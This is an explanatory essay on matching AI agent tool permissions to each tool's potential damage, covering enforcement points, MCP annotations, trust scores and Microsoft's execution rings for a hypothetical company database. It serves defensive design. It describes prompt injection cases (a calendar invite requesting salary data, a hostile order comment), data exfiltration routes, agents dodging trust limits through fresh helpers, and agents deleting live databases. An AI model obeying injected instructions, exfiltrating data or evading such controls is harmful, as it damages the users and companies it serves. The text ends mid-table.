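# Matching AI agent permissions to how much damage each tool can do

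## What an agent permission rule decides

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a database, edit a file or send an email. Some tools can do irreversible damage. A permission rule states which tool calls an agent may make, which need a person's approval first, and which the surrounding software refuses. Databases and operating systems have had permissions for decades, but those permissions mostly governed programs whose calls a programmer had fixed in advance. An agent chooses each call as it works, based on a request in ordinary language and the results of earlier calls, so nobody knows beforehand exactly which calls a task will involve.

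Agent permission rules mattered less when agents mostly looked things up. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, measured how this has changed using 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 on public servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers offer tools to agents. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something in the outside world, such as a file or a bank balance. Human checkers agreed with its sorting 81% of the time. Over the sixteen months, action tools' share of total usage rose from 27% to 65%.

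"Usage" here means downloads. Stein had no record of actual tool calls, could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download figures, and credited each download to every tool on the server. A developer who installs a browser-control server and never uses it to click anything still adds to the action total. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools when they aren't weighted by downloads. The 65% is therefore a rough figure, and it probably describes what developers try out better than what companies run every day. The direction of the trend is harder to attribute to the counting method, which stayed the same throughout. Most action tools support medium-stakes work like editing files, but the number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and agents in production have already deleted live databases.

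### The path of one tool call

A hypothetical company keeps its orders in a database and runs a data-analyst agent to answer staff questions about sales. The company has twelve tools. One, `db.query`, runs a command in SQL, the standard language for working with databases. Another, `db.drop_table`, deletes a whole table.

A sales manager asks the agent for revenue by region. The application passes the request to the model along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model has no connection to the database. All it can do is produce output that names a tool and fills in the arguments, which the application can then forward to the server that offers the tool. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (2026), minus some housekeeping fields, the forwarded message looks like this:

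```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "db.query",
            "arguments": {"sql": "SELECT region, SUM(amount) FROM orders GROUP BY region"}}}
```

Before the message goes out, it reaches the enforcement point, which is code outside the model that checks a tool call before it runs. This code has the tool's name, the arguments and the calling agent's identity, which should come from the agent's login rather than from anything the model wrote. It looks up the rules and returns a verdict. If the call is allowed, the server logs in to the database with its own credentials, runs the SQL and sends back the rows. The application adds the rows to the conversation, and the model either answers the manager or proposes another call.

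Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for the company's Claude models and states, "The model never runs anything on its own." One question can set off many turns of the loop, and the enforcement point has to check every one. Permission to read the orders does not include permission to email them to somebody. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that, for documents in general, a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next.

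The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to implement access controls and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but application developers have to build the approval step themselves. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP tools. Of these, 90.8% kept at least a partial log of tool activity and 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% waited for approval before running a tool. One of the applications, NextChat, logs the model's request but passes it straight to the tool. The study counted human approval steps, so the 37.2% could leave out strict applications that rely on automatic refusals.

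### Why the check sits outside the model

An easier alternative is to write "never delete tables" into the model's instructions, but models follow such instructions only most of the time. That may be good enough when the risk is a mistake in a summary, but not when it is a deleted table. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain that if a guard built on a model refuses the calls it should 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the other 1%. No one can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, although engineers can sometimes prove this for ordinary code.

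In a prompt injection, an attacker uses text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to give instructions that the agent wrongly follows. This works because the model receives the user's request and the outside material as one stream of text, with no reliable mark of which parts it should follow.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) work through a hypothetical case in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant reads the request and proposes a call to the personnel system, then an email. Whether or not anyone recognises the request as an attack, the enforcement point refuses both calls, because the task came with permission only to read the calendar and because the calls stem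 from untrusted text.

The attacker here is trying to exploit what security researchers have long called the confused deputy problem, in which a program that holds authority on behalf of one party misuses it for another party who lacks that authority. The assistant can open the personnel system, but whoever wrote the invitation cannot. The invented company is exposed in the same way, because a customer with no access to the database can type a hostile instruction into the comment field of an order, and the analyst agent that reads the comment has that access.

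*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested two small open models against injection attacks behind a rule-based monitor. Of 156 attacks on each model, 2 succeeded with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 12 with Qwen2.5-7B. All the successful attacks were in a single task, in which the attack falsified content that the policy let the agent write. The success rate varied with how readily the model followed the injection, but the kind of attack that could succeed stayed the same. Both models are tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about today's agents from these rates. The limit on which attacks can succeed carries over better because it comes from the monitor.

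Model training is still useful. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a first filter that reduces the number of bad proposals, with the external check as the authority. The external check has its own conditions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system whose monitor comes with a machine-checked proof, but the guarantees hold only if the monitor's information about the environment is accurate and every consequential call passes through it. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a similar system, adds that the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. It also acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. A complete policy may be the hardest condition to meet in practice, because the people who write it can forget requirements.

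Where a rule is enforced also involves a trade-off. An enforcement point close to the model has access to more information about the task, but calls may bypass it. Surapani and colleagues note that a check at the database is harder to bypass but can often identify only the credential making the request, not the person whose question led to it.

### Allow, ask and deny

A permission decision has three possible outcomes. "Allow" means the call runs at once. "Ask" means the enforcement point holds the call until a person approves or refuses it, and "deny" means the call does not run. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents under a policy, writes the decision as a function:

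D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

It uses "prompt" to mean "ask". The inputs include the arguments, so one tool can get different verdicts on different calls. For example, the company might allow `db.query` on the orders table and deny it on payroll. State covers whatever else is true at the time of the call.

Commercial products use the same three outcomes. Docker's *Permissions* sorts tools into those that run automatically, those that need confirmation and those the software blocks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has allow, ask and deny rules. According to its documentation, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software permits.

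A tool's appearance in the agent's list shows only that the agent could call it, so Zhou and Zhang separate availability from authorization. They also distinguish a permission, which is a standing item of policy, from an approval, which is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation. Documents that the agent retrieves can grant neither a permission nor an approval. For example, a company directory may supply the right address for a report, and the enforcement point may take that into account, but no text in the directory can authorize sending the report.

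### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Under role-based access control, a company attaches permissions to a role, such as data analyst, and any agent with that role gets them. Under attribute-based access control, the company writes rules for deciding each call based on facts about the caller, the object, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let an analyst agent query any table that the company has not marked as personal data.

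Roles are easy to administer and read, but they are coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions ought to vary with the customer and the state of the ticket. Attributes can capture that variation, provided someone trustworthy supplies them. If the agent fills in the "purpose" field of its own request, the rule relies on the model it governs. Surapani and colleagues conclude that agents need both roles for broad entitlements and attributes for individual calls.

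Both methods serve the principle of least privilege, under which an agent should hold only the permissions its task needs. Those permissions are hard to determine because they depend on both the request and how the agent carries it out. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent can prepare a report on the company's own machines or send the records to an outside service, and only the second option requires permission to disclose the records.

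A company writes a role in advance for a whole job, so the role will nearly always permit somewhat more than any single request requires. That is a reason to keep roles narrow and not let anything else widen them.

### The role test and the trust test

A full rule for the analyst agent combines three separate judgments. The first is how dangerous the tool is, meaning how much harm a wrong call can do and whether anyone can reverse it. `db.drop_table` is equally dangerous whoever calls it. The second is how far the company trusts this particular agent, given its identity, its record and any assessment it has been through. That trust can change from week to week. The third is what the role is for. Analysts answer questions about data, which does not involve deleting tables.

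Danger and trust belong in one test. The company rates each tool by the harm it can do, sets a minimum trust level to match, and compares the agent's trust score with that minimum. The role gets a test to itself. A call must pass both:

may proceed = (the role permits this call) AND (the agent's trust ≥ the tool's minimum)

The enforcement point denies any call that fails either test. A call that passes both can still end in "ask" if the rule requires a person's approval.

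The logic of *LEANGUARD* shows why the "and" matters. The system allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the evaluation runs without error. Adding a permit can therefore only widen what an agent may do, while adding a requirement can only narrow it. In the company's rule, the role supplies the permits and the trust level is a requirement, so high trust never widens what a role allows. If the company had written trust as a permit instead ("any agent above this score may call any tool"), a high enough score would open every tool to every role.

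An agent's record of good behaviour counts only within its role, where it gives the agent access to tools that a newer agent cannot yet use. This limit is needed because a trust score summarises the past, and prompt injection works even on agents with spotless records. When the analyst agent reads the hostile comment in an order, its high score will not help, but its role will still exclude `db.drop_table`. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that a risk score may determine whether an otherwise permitted call needs extra approval or logging, but must not replace a fixed check where the constraint is non-negotiable.

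The design refuses some harmless calls. If an analyst agent with a perfect record tries to delete a scratch table it made an hour ago, it gets the same refusal as any other analyst agent. Someone at the company then has to change the role or temporarily assign the agent a broader one.

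## Rating tools by the damage they can do

The company has to rate a tool's criticality, or how dangerous it is, before it can set a minimum trust level for that tool. Software companies and researchers have published several rating schemes, all of which require someone to collect facts about each tool first.

### Taking the inventory

Most of the list is easy to get. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a `tools/list` request, which a server answers with the tools it offers. A single reply may leave tools out, because a long list arrives in pages and a server may offer different tools to different logins. The company therefore has to request every page with each login its agents use, and do so again when a server adds tools. Tools built into the agent's own application, such as a command line, don't appear in any server's list, so someone has to add them by hand.

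Someone who knows the system behind each tool then records four facts:

1. Whether the tool only reads. Such a tool doesn't create, change or delete data in any system, including systems other than the one it reads from.
2. Whether anyone can undo its effect, and for how long. The entry should name the method, and someone should have tried it. The time limit matters because people may not notice a mistake for days.
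3. What data it reaches. This depends on the login the server uses. A tool that agents have only ever used on the orders table may still be able to read payroll.
4. Whether it touches production, meaning the live systems the business runs on. A deleted table in a test database is a nuisance. If one tool works on both test and live systems, it counts as touching production.

The hypothetical company's twelve tools look like this:

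| Tool | What a call does | Can staff undo it? | Data within reach | Production? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `db.describe_schema` | Reads the names of tables and columns | Nothing to undo | Names only, no records | Yes |
| `db.query` (SELECT only) | Reads the rows that match a query | Nothing to undo | Sales tables | Yes |
| `db.list_deleted_rows` | Reads rows that are awaiting final deletion | Nothing to undo | Sales tables | Yes |
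| `db.export_csv` | Reads a whole table and returns it as text | Nothing to undo | Every table, including customers | Yes |
| `report.write` | Saves a report in a folder all staff can open | Yes, from version history | Anything the agent has read | No |
| `message.send` | Sends a message to any address | No | Anything the agent has read | No |
| `db.update_rows` | Overwrites values in existing rows | For 30 days, by hand, from a change log | Sales tables | Yes |
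| `db.delete_rows` | Deletes rows | For 30 days | Sales tables | Yes |
| `db.drop_table` | Deletes a table and everything in it | Only back to last night's backup | Every table | Yes |
| `db.truncate_table` | Empties a table but keeps its columns | Only back to last night's backup | Every table | Yes |
| `backup.purge` | Deletes backups | No | All backups | Yes |
| `sql.execute` | Runs any SQL statement | Depends on the statement | Every table | Yes |

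Dropping or truncating a table also deletes the data needed for the 30-day recovery. The company can then restore only from the nightly backup, and it permanently loses any orders that arrived after that backup. SELECT, the SQL command for reading rows, can still slow a live database if the query is heavy enough, so the company limits how long a query may run.

### Read, write and delete

GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code, has the simplest of the four schemes compared here. Its *Agent tool governance*, which documents a feature still in beta, sorts tools into three classes. Read tools only retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify resources, and delete tools "delete or irreversibly remove resources". GitLab's proposal for the feature, *DAP Tool Permissions*, explains that administrators had no way to block destructive tools that nobody had anticipated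 when setting up an agent.

Three classes are quick to apply, and most people would agree on which one a tool belongs in. But the delete class covers both `db.delete_rows`, which staff can undo for a month, and `backup.purge`, which they can't undo. The write class covers both `report.write` and `db.update_rows`, although a bad update can set every price in the sales tables to zero. By default, GitLab asks for approval before both writes and deletes, so the distinction between them has no effect until an administrator changes the setting for a class or a tool.

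### The four MCP annotations

MCP lets a server describe its own tools with four optional yes-or-no annotations. Their definitions appear in the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers:

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes can destroy something, not just add to it | True |
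| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so an application should treat a tool with no annotations as one that can destroy data and reach the outside world. `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter mainly for tools that change something, and `idempotentHint` is more useful for deciding whether to retry a call than for judging how dangerous the tool is. For example, dropping a table is idempotent because a second call does no further harm, even though the first destroys the data.

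The specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because whoever runs the server writes them. A server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog. When the annotations were first under review, according to the post, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how an application could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted applications to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it. In practice, many servers provide no annotations, and most applications trust any server the user has installed.

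Because the company wrote its own database server, it is less worried about malicious labels than about what accurate annotations leave out. No annotation covers recovery or how private the data is. `destructiveHint` is true for both `db.delete_rows` and `db.drop_table`, and `readOnlyHint` is true for both `db.describe_schema` and `db.export_csv`. GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, one of six proposals that a Model Context Protocol interest group has taken up. The group is also considering annotations that change from call to call, which would suit tools like `sql.execute` because their effect depends entirely on the argument.

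### Labels for severity and privacy

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, rate how bad an effect is as well as what kind of effect it is. Their system, SEAgent, tracks how information moves between an agent's tools and blocks dangerous flows. It relies on five labels for each tool:

- The object is local, external or physical (a door lock, for example).
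- The action is read, write or execute.
- Sensitivity is low, moderate or high.
- Privacy records whether the output is general or personal.
- Integrity records whether the output is trustworthy or might contain malicious text.

The sensitivity levels are adapted from FIPS 199, a US government standard for rating the security of information systems. Low means a negligible security or privacy risk. Moderate means the operation may affect the user's status or the system's integrity but does no direct harm. High means it may cause irreversible harm or financial loss, or endanger someone's safety. On this scale `db.drop_table` is high and `db.delete_rows` is arguably moderate as long as the recovery works, whereas GitLab's classes can't distinguish the two.

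Severity is also harder to judge than the kind of action. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators independently label 80 tools from their descriptions, inputs and outputs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.0 for the object, 0.89 for the action and 0.77 for sensitivity, the lowest of the five labels. In one case, the model rated a tool for opening web pages as low, but the humans chose moderate because the tool could lead a user to a phishing site. o1 dates from 2024, and a current model might match human ratings better. Even so, a tool's description doesn't show whether a particular company has a working backup.

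The study is inconsistent about tools that read private data. Its published criteria leave their rating open, but its instructions for the labelling model rate any tool that reads, downloads or edits private data as high in sensitivity. This matters because one of SEAgent's rules stops data from flowing into an email only if the source tool is rated both personal in privacy and high in sensitivity. If a labeller treated a customer export as only a read and rated it lower, that rule would not stop an agent from emailing the customer list.

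### Microsoft's rings and risk weights

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project, goes a step further and converts the facts about an action directly into the privilege an agent needs. The privilege levels are four "rings", numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 3 (the least). An agent may take an action if its own ring is at least as privileged as the ring the action requires. Microsoft's decision record, *Use four execution rings instead of RBAC for runtime privilege* (2026), explains that roles alone do not capture risk or reversibility, and that the project wanted a small set of levels that "maps directly to blast radius". ("RBAC" is role-based access control.)

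The draft specification, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), derives the required ring from three entries in each action's record. The order of the tests matters, since the first match decides:

```text
if the action is administrative:              ring 0
else if it is irreversible and not a read:    ring 1
else if it is a read:                         ring 3
else:                                         ring 2
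```

Agents with no track record start in ring 3, and rings 2 and 1 require progressively higher trust scores. Agents can't use ring 0 through the normal interface, because a human engineer has to vouch for those actions.

Each action also gets a default risk weight between 0 and 1, which depends only on reversibility. The weight is the midpoint of a range that Microsoft set: 0.2 for a fully reversible action (0.1 to 0.3), 0.65 for a partly reversible one (0.5 to 0.8) and 0.95 for an irreversible one (0.9 to 1.0). It is not an estimate of how likely or how harmful an accident would be. Microsoft's tutorial, *Execution Sandboxing*, instead uses the bottom of the range, with 0.1 for reading a file and 0.9 for deploying software.

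Many of the company's tools get sensible ring assignments. `report.write` and `db.delete_rows` go in ring 2, and `db.truncate_table` goes in ring 1. The company marks `backup.purge` as administrative because only maintenance staff have reason to delete backups. That puts it in ring 0, where no agent can use it.

Partly reversible actions are easy to underrate, though. Ring 1 covers only wholly irreversible writes, so a partly reversible write goes in ring 2. An administrator who knows about the nightly backups could reasonably record `db.drop_table` as partly reversible, which would make it available to any agent the company trusts to save a report. "Irreversible" is the safer entry, because restoring the backup would still lose every order placed since the previous night.

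The time limit on undoing an action doesn't affect the ring either, so an action that staff can reverse for five minutes goes in the same ring as one they can reverse for a day. The longest window the record accepts is a day (86,400 seconds), so the company can't enter the 30-day window for `db.delete_rows`.

The derivation also treats all irreversible writes as equally serious. It puts `message.send` in ring 1 with `db.truncate_table`, because nobody can unsend a message. But a muddled note to a colleague is much less serious than an empty orders table. Ji and colleagues' labelling instructions give sending email as an example of moderate sensitivity.

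### Why a read can need a high rating

The most serious gap in the derivation is that it puts `db.export_csv` in ring 3, where an agent needs the least trust. The tool counts as a read because it changes nothing, but one call can return the name, address and order history of every customer.

The export would still need the least trust even if it were marked as irreversible on the grounds that nobody can take back a leaked list, because the test for irreversible actions exempts reads. Marking it would only raise its risk weight to 0.95, the highest default.

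The toolkit also gives agents in ring 3 no network or file access by default, which makes it harder for them to pass on what they read. But an agent in ring 2 can make the same export and then use `report.write` to save the customer list where all staff can open it. Administrators can override the ring for a particular action, which is probably the right fix, but someone first has to realise that the export needs an override. Microsoft acknowledges in its decision record that the rings are coarse and that detailed authorization has to come from other rules.

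Leakage, like deletion, is also a serious concern. Microsoft's tutorial lists data exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data, first among the things a misbehaving agent can do. Stanford University calls it the primary risk of agents that work for one person under that person's credentials.

The company gives each tool two ratings, one for damage and one for confidentiality, because the two kinds of harm need different protection. A backup helps after a deletion but not after a leak, while hiding customers' contact details from an agent prevents a leak but doesn't stop the agent from deleting a table. A single scale that measured only destruction would rate the export as harmless. If the scale measured harm in general, the export would rate close to `db.drop_table`, and the rating would no longer indicate what kind of protection the tool needs.

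A confidentiality rating also has to cover tools that send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls three capabilities that together allow data theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The Model Context Protocol blog concludes from this that a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has. Just two tools give the company's agent all three capabilities. `db.query` reads private sales records and order comments written by outsiders, and `message.send` can send text to any address. `message.send` therefore gets a high confidentiality rating even though it doesn't read any data.

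### Rating by the worst permitted argument

Some tools do whatever their argument specifies. For example, `sql.execute` runs any SQL statement, so a call might count yesterday's orders or delete the orders table. Such tools are common enough that the MCP specification includes one, `execute_sql`, among its examples.

A tool's rating should reflect the worst argument that would actually go through, not its typical use, because the agent chooses the argument on each call, and during a prompt injection an attacker may effectively choose it. Ji and colleagues keep arguments out of their tool labels for this reason. Even if 99% of calls to `sql.execute` are harmless reads, its damage rating should reflect a call that drops a table, and its confidentiality rating should reflect one that reads out every customer record.

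`db.query` also accepts SQL, but its login can only read, and only from the sales tables, so the database rejects a command to drop a table. The worst permitted argument is a query that returns all the sales records, which does no damage but discloses a moderate amount. If the login could write and "SELECT only" appeared only in the tool's description, `db.query` would need the same damage rating as `sql.execute`.

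The same reasoning applies to general-purpose tools that only read. One tool listed in GitLab's *Agent tools* can send a read-only request to any GitLab API endpoint. Its damage rating can be low, but its confidentiality rating has to match the most private data its login can retrieve.

This rule rates flexible tools as more dangerous than they usually are, and it will keep agents from making many harmless calls. Splitting the tool fixes this. For example, `db.query` does the part of `sql.execute` that analysts need most, and it can have a much lower rating because it leaves out the destructive part.

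### The company's ratings

The company uses four levels of damage:

- Low: the tool changes nothing.
- Moderate: staff can put the effect right easily, or live with it.
- High: the tool can disrupt production, but staff can recover everything if they act in time.
- Critical: the tool can permanently destroy production data or the backups.

A tool rates low for confidentiality if it exposes no records, moderate if it exposes business records inside the company, and high if it exposes customers' personal data in bulk or can send data outside the company. The table lists these ratings alongside GitLab's classes and Microsoft's rings, and it records dropping or truncating a database table as irreversible.

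| Tool | GitLab class | Microsoft ring | Damage | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `db.describe_schema` | Read | 3 | Low | Low |
| `db.query` (SELECT only) | Read | 3 | Low | Moderate |
| `db.list_deleted_rows` | Read | 3 | Low | Moderate |
| `db.export_csv` | Read | 3 | Low | High |
| `report.write` | Write | 2 | Moderate | Moderate |
| `message.send` | Write | 1 | Moderate | High |
| `db.update_rows` | Write | 2 | High | Low |
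| `db.delete_rows` | Delete | 2 | High | Low |
| `db.drop_table` | Delete | 1 | Critical | Low |
| `db.truncate_table` | Delete | 1 | Critical | Low |
| `backup.purge` | Delete | 0 | Critical | Low |
| `sql.execute` | No single class | 1 | Critical | High |

A few of these ratings are close calls. `db.update_rows` and `db.delete_rows` share a rating, but a bad update may be more harmful because wrong prices can go unnoticed until the 30 days have passed, while missing rows are fairly easy to spot. `report.write` would need a high confidentiality rating if people outside the company could open the shared folder. Ji and colleagues found the least agreement on severity, so it makes sense for two people to rate each tool separately and keep the higher rating if they can't settle a difference.

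The ratings also depend on arrangements that someone else at the company may change. If the database team cut the recovery period for deleted rows from 30 days to one, a mistaken deletion on Friday evening would be permanent by Monday morning. `db.delete_rows` would then become critical, even though the tool hadn't changed.

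## Setting the minimum trust level for a tool

Once the company has rated its tools, it can set the minimum trust score an agent needs to call each one. To do this, it needs a score that measures something relevant and a reason for choosing one minimum over another.

### Clearances and risk-adaptive control

Governments have long matched people to documents in much the same way. An official marks a document as confidential, secret or top secret, and a reader needs a clearance at least that high. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned this into a mathematical model for computers in the 1970s, and *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) cites their model among the foundations of an open-source trust system for AI agents. Besides a clearance, the reader of a government document needs a work-related reason to see it. This "need to know" serves the same purpose as the role test in the company's rule.

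A clearance typically lasts for years. Risk-adaptive access control instead weighs trust against risk at every request, so an employee might be able to open a file in the office but not from an unknown laptop. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, propose the following ratio for agents:

safety margin = trust in the current plan ÷ risk of the action

A high margin means "allow", a medium one means "ask" and a low one means "deny". Risk is the highest of three scores for the confidentiality of the data, how hard the action is to reverse and how far its effects could spread. Trust is a product of several factors between 0 and 1, so a single low factor, such as one for an unreliable source of information, keeps trust low. One of the paper's worked cases requires a margin of 1.2, so an action with a risk above 0.83 fails even with perfect trust.

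*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes a scheme closer to the company's rule. The software that assigns tasks rates each task's risk, picks a matching trust threshold and chooses only among agents that meet it. An agent whose trust level falls below a global minimum loses all its credentials. The paper doesn't test the scheme or suggest values for the thresholds.

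A minimum trust score in a policy may rate the tool rather than the agent. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) gives a sample policy that lets an analyst role use a text summariser up to 1,000 times a day, provided the summariser meets a minimum trust score. The score depends on factors such as whether the tool's software is up to date and has known vulnerabilities, but the paper leaves the formula to future work. Such a check can keep agents away from unsafe tools, but it doesn't stop an untrustworthy agent from calling a destructive tool such as `db.drop_table`.

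### What goes into a trust score

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has one of the more detailed scoring schemes. Its draft specification, *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), requires each agent to have a cryptographic key that proves its identity and a human sponsor who answers for what it does. Meeting these requirements earns the agent no points. The sponsor's email address must contain an @ sign, but the specification only recommends checking that the sponsor is real.

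Points come from behaviour. A new agent starts at 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and its score is a weighted total of five components:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Compliance with policy | 25% |
| Security behaviour | 25% |
| Quality of output | 20% |
| Efficient use of resources | 15% |
| Dealings with other agents | 15% |

Each event sends a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good) to one of the components, which then moves a tenth of the way towards it:

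new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × signal

Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* explains which events count toward an agent's score. A successful task sends a 1 to both the compliance and quality components, while a failed task sends a 0 to quality only. If every component starts at the midpoint, ten successes in a row bring a new agent to about 647, close to the tutorial's sample log entry, in which ten tasks without violations take an agent from 500 to 650.

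Other designs use separate measures of trust. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, keeps an agent's identity verification tier separate from its behaviour score, so that a well-documented newcomer doesn't look like an agent with a long record. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, scores five habits: whether the agent's confidence matches its results, and whether it asks for help at the right moments, finishes tasks, has to reverse its own decisions, and adapts after a refusal. Sato argues against merging these scores because an overconfident agent needs a different response from one that often has to undo its work.

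### How a score falls

A score also needs to fall when an agent misbehaves or its record grows old. By default, Microsoft's scheme deducts up to 100 points from an agent for a serious incident, and fewer points from agents that have worked with it. It also deducts two points for every hour since an agent's last positive signal, down to a minimum score of 100.

Two points an hour is fast for an office tool. If the data-analyst agent finishes work on Friday at 6 p.m. with a score of 800 and starts again on Monday at 8 a.m., it has lost 124 points and any access that requires a score of 700. Sato's scores decay much more slowly, with the gap between each score and a neutral 0.5 halving every 30 to 60 days, depending on the habit. This makes more sense for the company, since an idle weekend is hardly a reason to trust an agent less, while its tasks or data might have changed after several months.

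A distrusted agent could also get around the minimum by launching a new helper with a clean record. Microsoft's scheme gives the helper a trust ceiling no higher than its parent's. Quadri's system also takes points off the parent when a helper misbehaves, because otherwise an agent could keep a clean record by delegating all its risky work.

The company also has to decide what happens when the enforcement point can't find an agent's score. Under Microsoft's specification, trust checks should fail closed, meaning that an error leads to a refusal, but a failed score lookup returns 500, the score of a new agent. During an outage, an agent that had fallen to 150 would be treated as if it scored 500, so the company treats a missing score as zero.

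### Rings and temporary elevation

The score thresholds Microsoft published for the toolkit's four rings in April 2026 differ from those it published in May. The April figures come from *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft blog post (mosiddi, 2026), and the May figures come from Microsoft's draft specification for the rings.

| Ring | April 2026 (out of 1,000) | May 2026 (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
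| 0 | 900 or more | Never through a score |
| 1 | 700 or more | Above 0.95, plus consensus |
| 2 | 400 or more | Above 0.60 |
| 3 | Below 400 | Everyone else |

"Consensus" is a yes-or-no input to the May rule. The May score also takes the agent's circumstances into account, so 800 on the April scale may not be equivalent to 0.80 on the May scale. If the two are equivalent, the agent is in ring 1 under the April figures and ring 2 under the May figures. Given the ring assignments in the previous section, it could then call `db.truncate_table` under the April figures, subject to its role, but not under the May figures.

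The May figures nominally apply now, because they are later and the specification requires every implementation to follow its rule for assigning rings. But the specification is still a draft, and it also lists a threshold of 0.70 for "Ring enforcer Ring 1 access", which its step-by-step check never uses. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor* page describes the software as a public preview that may change before general release, and the April post says companies can configure the thresholds. The company therefore has to check the values in the version it has installed.

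Mixing the two sets would give new agents too much access. The April post says new agents start in ring 3, but combining its thresholds with the identity specification's starting score of 500 would put every new agent in ring 2, where it could delete rows on its first day.

An agent can also enter a higher ring temporarily. Under the May draft, it needs a score of at least 0.85 and an attestation from its sponsor to enter ring 1 this way. The elevation lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most, then expires automatically. An agent at 0.90 with that attestation qualifies, although it falls short of permanent ring 1 access.

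A five-minute elevation is better than leaving a powerful permission in place after the job is done, but it still gives an agent time to do damage. Ring 1 has a default limit of 50 requests a second, so an elevated agent could make about 15,000 calls before the elevation ran out, and it needs only one to delete the orders table. The elevation also covers every ring 1 action the agent's role permits, not just the one the sponsor had in mind.

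### Deriving a threshold from expected loss

None of these documents explains why a threshold should be 0.95 rather than 0.90. The company can work out what evidence it needs by comparing the harm a mistake could do with the benefit of skipping human review.

Suppose that each unattended call saves $20 of staff time and that a wrong deletion nobody can undo costs $500,000. These figures are illustrative. If a fraction p of the agent's deletions are wrong, leaving it unattended gains, on average:

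$20 − ($500,000 × p) per call

The gain is positive only if p is below 20/500,000, or 1 in 25,000. This assumes the person would catch every wrong deletion. If they caught only half, the check would be worth less and the break-even rate would rise to 1 in 12,500.

The next step is to work out how many correct deletions would show that the agent is this reliable. If its true error rate is p, the chance of n deletions in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

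(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3/n to be as low as 1 in 25,000, n has to be about 75,000. At 20 table deletions a day, that would take over ten years. A person would also have to check every deletion during the trial, which would cost $1.5 million, or three times the loss the company is trying to avoid. A single error would raise the number of deletions needed to about 119,000. A less cautious company might use an average estimate of the error rate instead of the upper bound, but it would still need roughly 25,000 deletions without an error.

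But if staff can undo a wrong deletion for $200, the break-even error rate is 20/200, or 1 in 10, and about 30 clean deletions are enough. The company could collect those in a couple of days, for $600 in checking. So a working recovery process does far more to justify unattended deletion than any realistic record of clean deletions.

The $200 figure depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. Suppose one in a hundred wrong row deletions goes unnoticed until the 30-day recovery period has passed, and then costs $50,000. The average cost of a wrong deletion rises to about $700 and the number of clean trials to about 105.

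The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and comparable to later calls. Thirty deletions of test rows that all follow the same template are closer to one trial than to thirty. If the company replaces the model behind the agent, the old trials may be weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

### The company's minimum levels

The company uses a scale of 0 to 1,000, with new agents starting at 500. It takes the higher of a tool's damage and confidentiality ratings and sets these minimums:

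| Tools | Higher rating | Minimum score | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| `db.describe_schema` | Low | 300 | None |
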